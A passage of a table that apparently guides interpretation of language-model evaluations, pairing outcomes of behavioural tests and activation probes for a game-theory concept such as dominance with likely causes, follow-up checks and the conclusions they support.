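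| The model passes and the probe finds nothing | The probe is looking in the wrong place or for the wrong form of the information, or the model uses a shortcut | Probe for something the model must represent, try other layers and kinds of probe, then test new near misses | The model applies the term reliably to tables like those in the test. The failed probe supports no claim about how |
| The model fails and the probe finds dominance | The cut-off between YES and NO is in the wrong place, the model doesn't connect the distinction to the phrase, or its answers don't depend on the distinction | Calculate the AUC of the answer margin, add worked examples to the prompt, and ask about best replies without using the phrase | The activations carry the distinction, but the model isn't reliable with the term in this form of the test |
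| The model fails and the probe finds nothing | The model hasn't learned the rule, or the question is too demanding and the probe too weak | Simplify the question, supply the definition, let the model write out its reasoning, and check the probe on an easier property | There is no evidence so far that the model understands the term. If it still fails the simpler questions, it probably doesn't |
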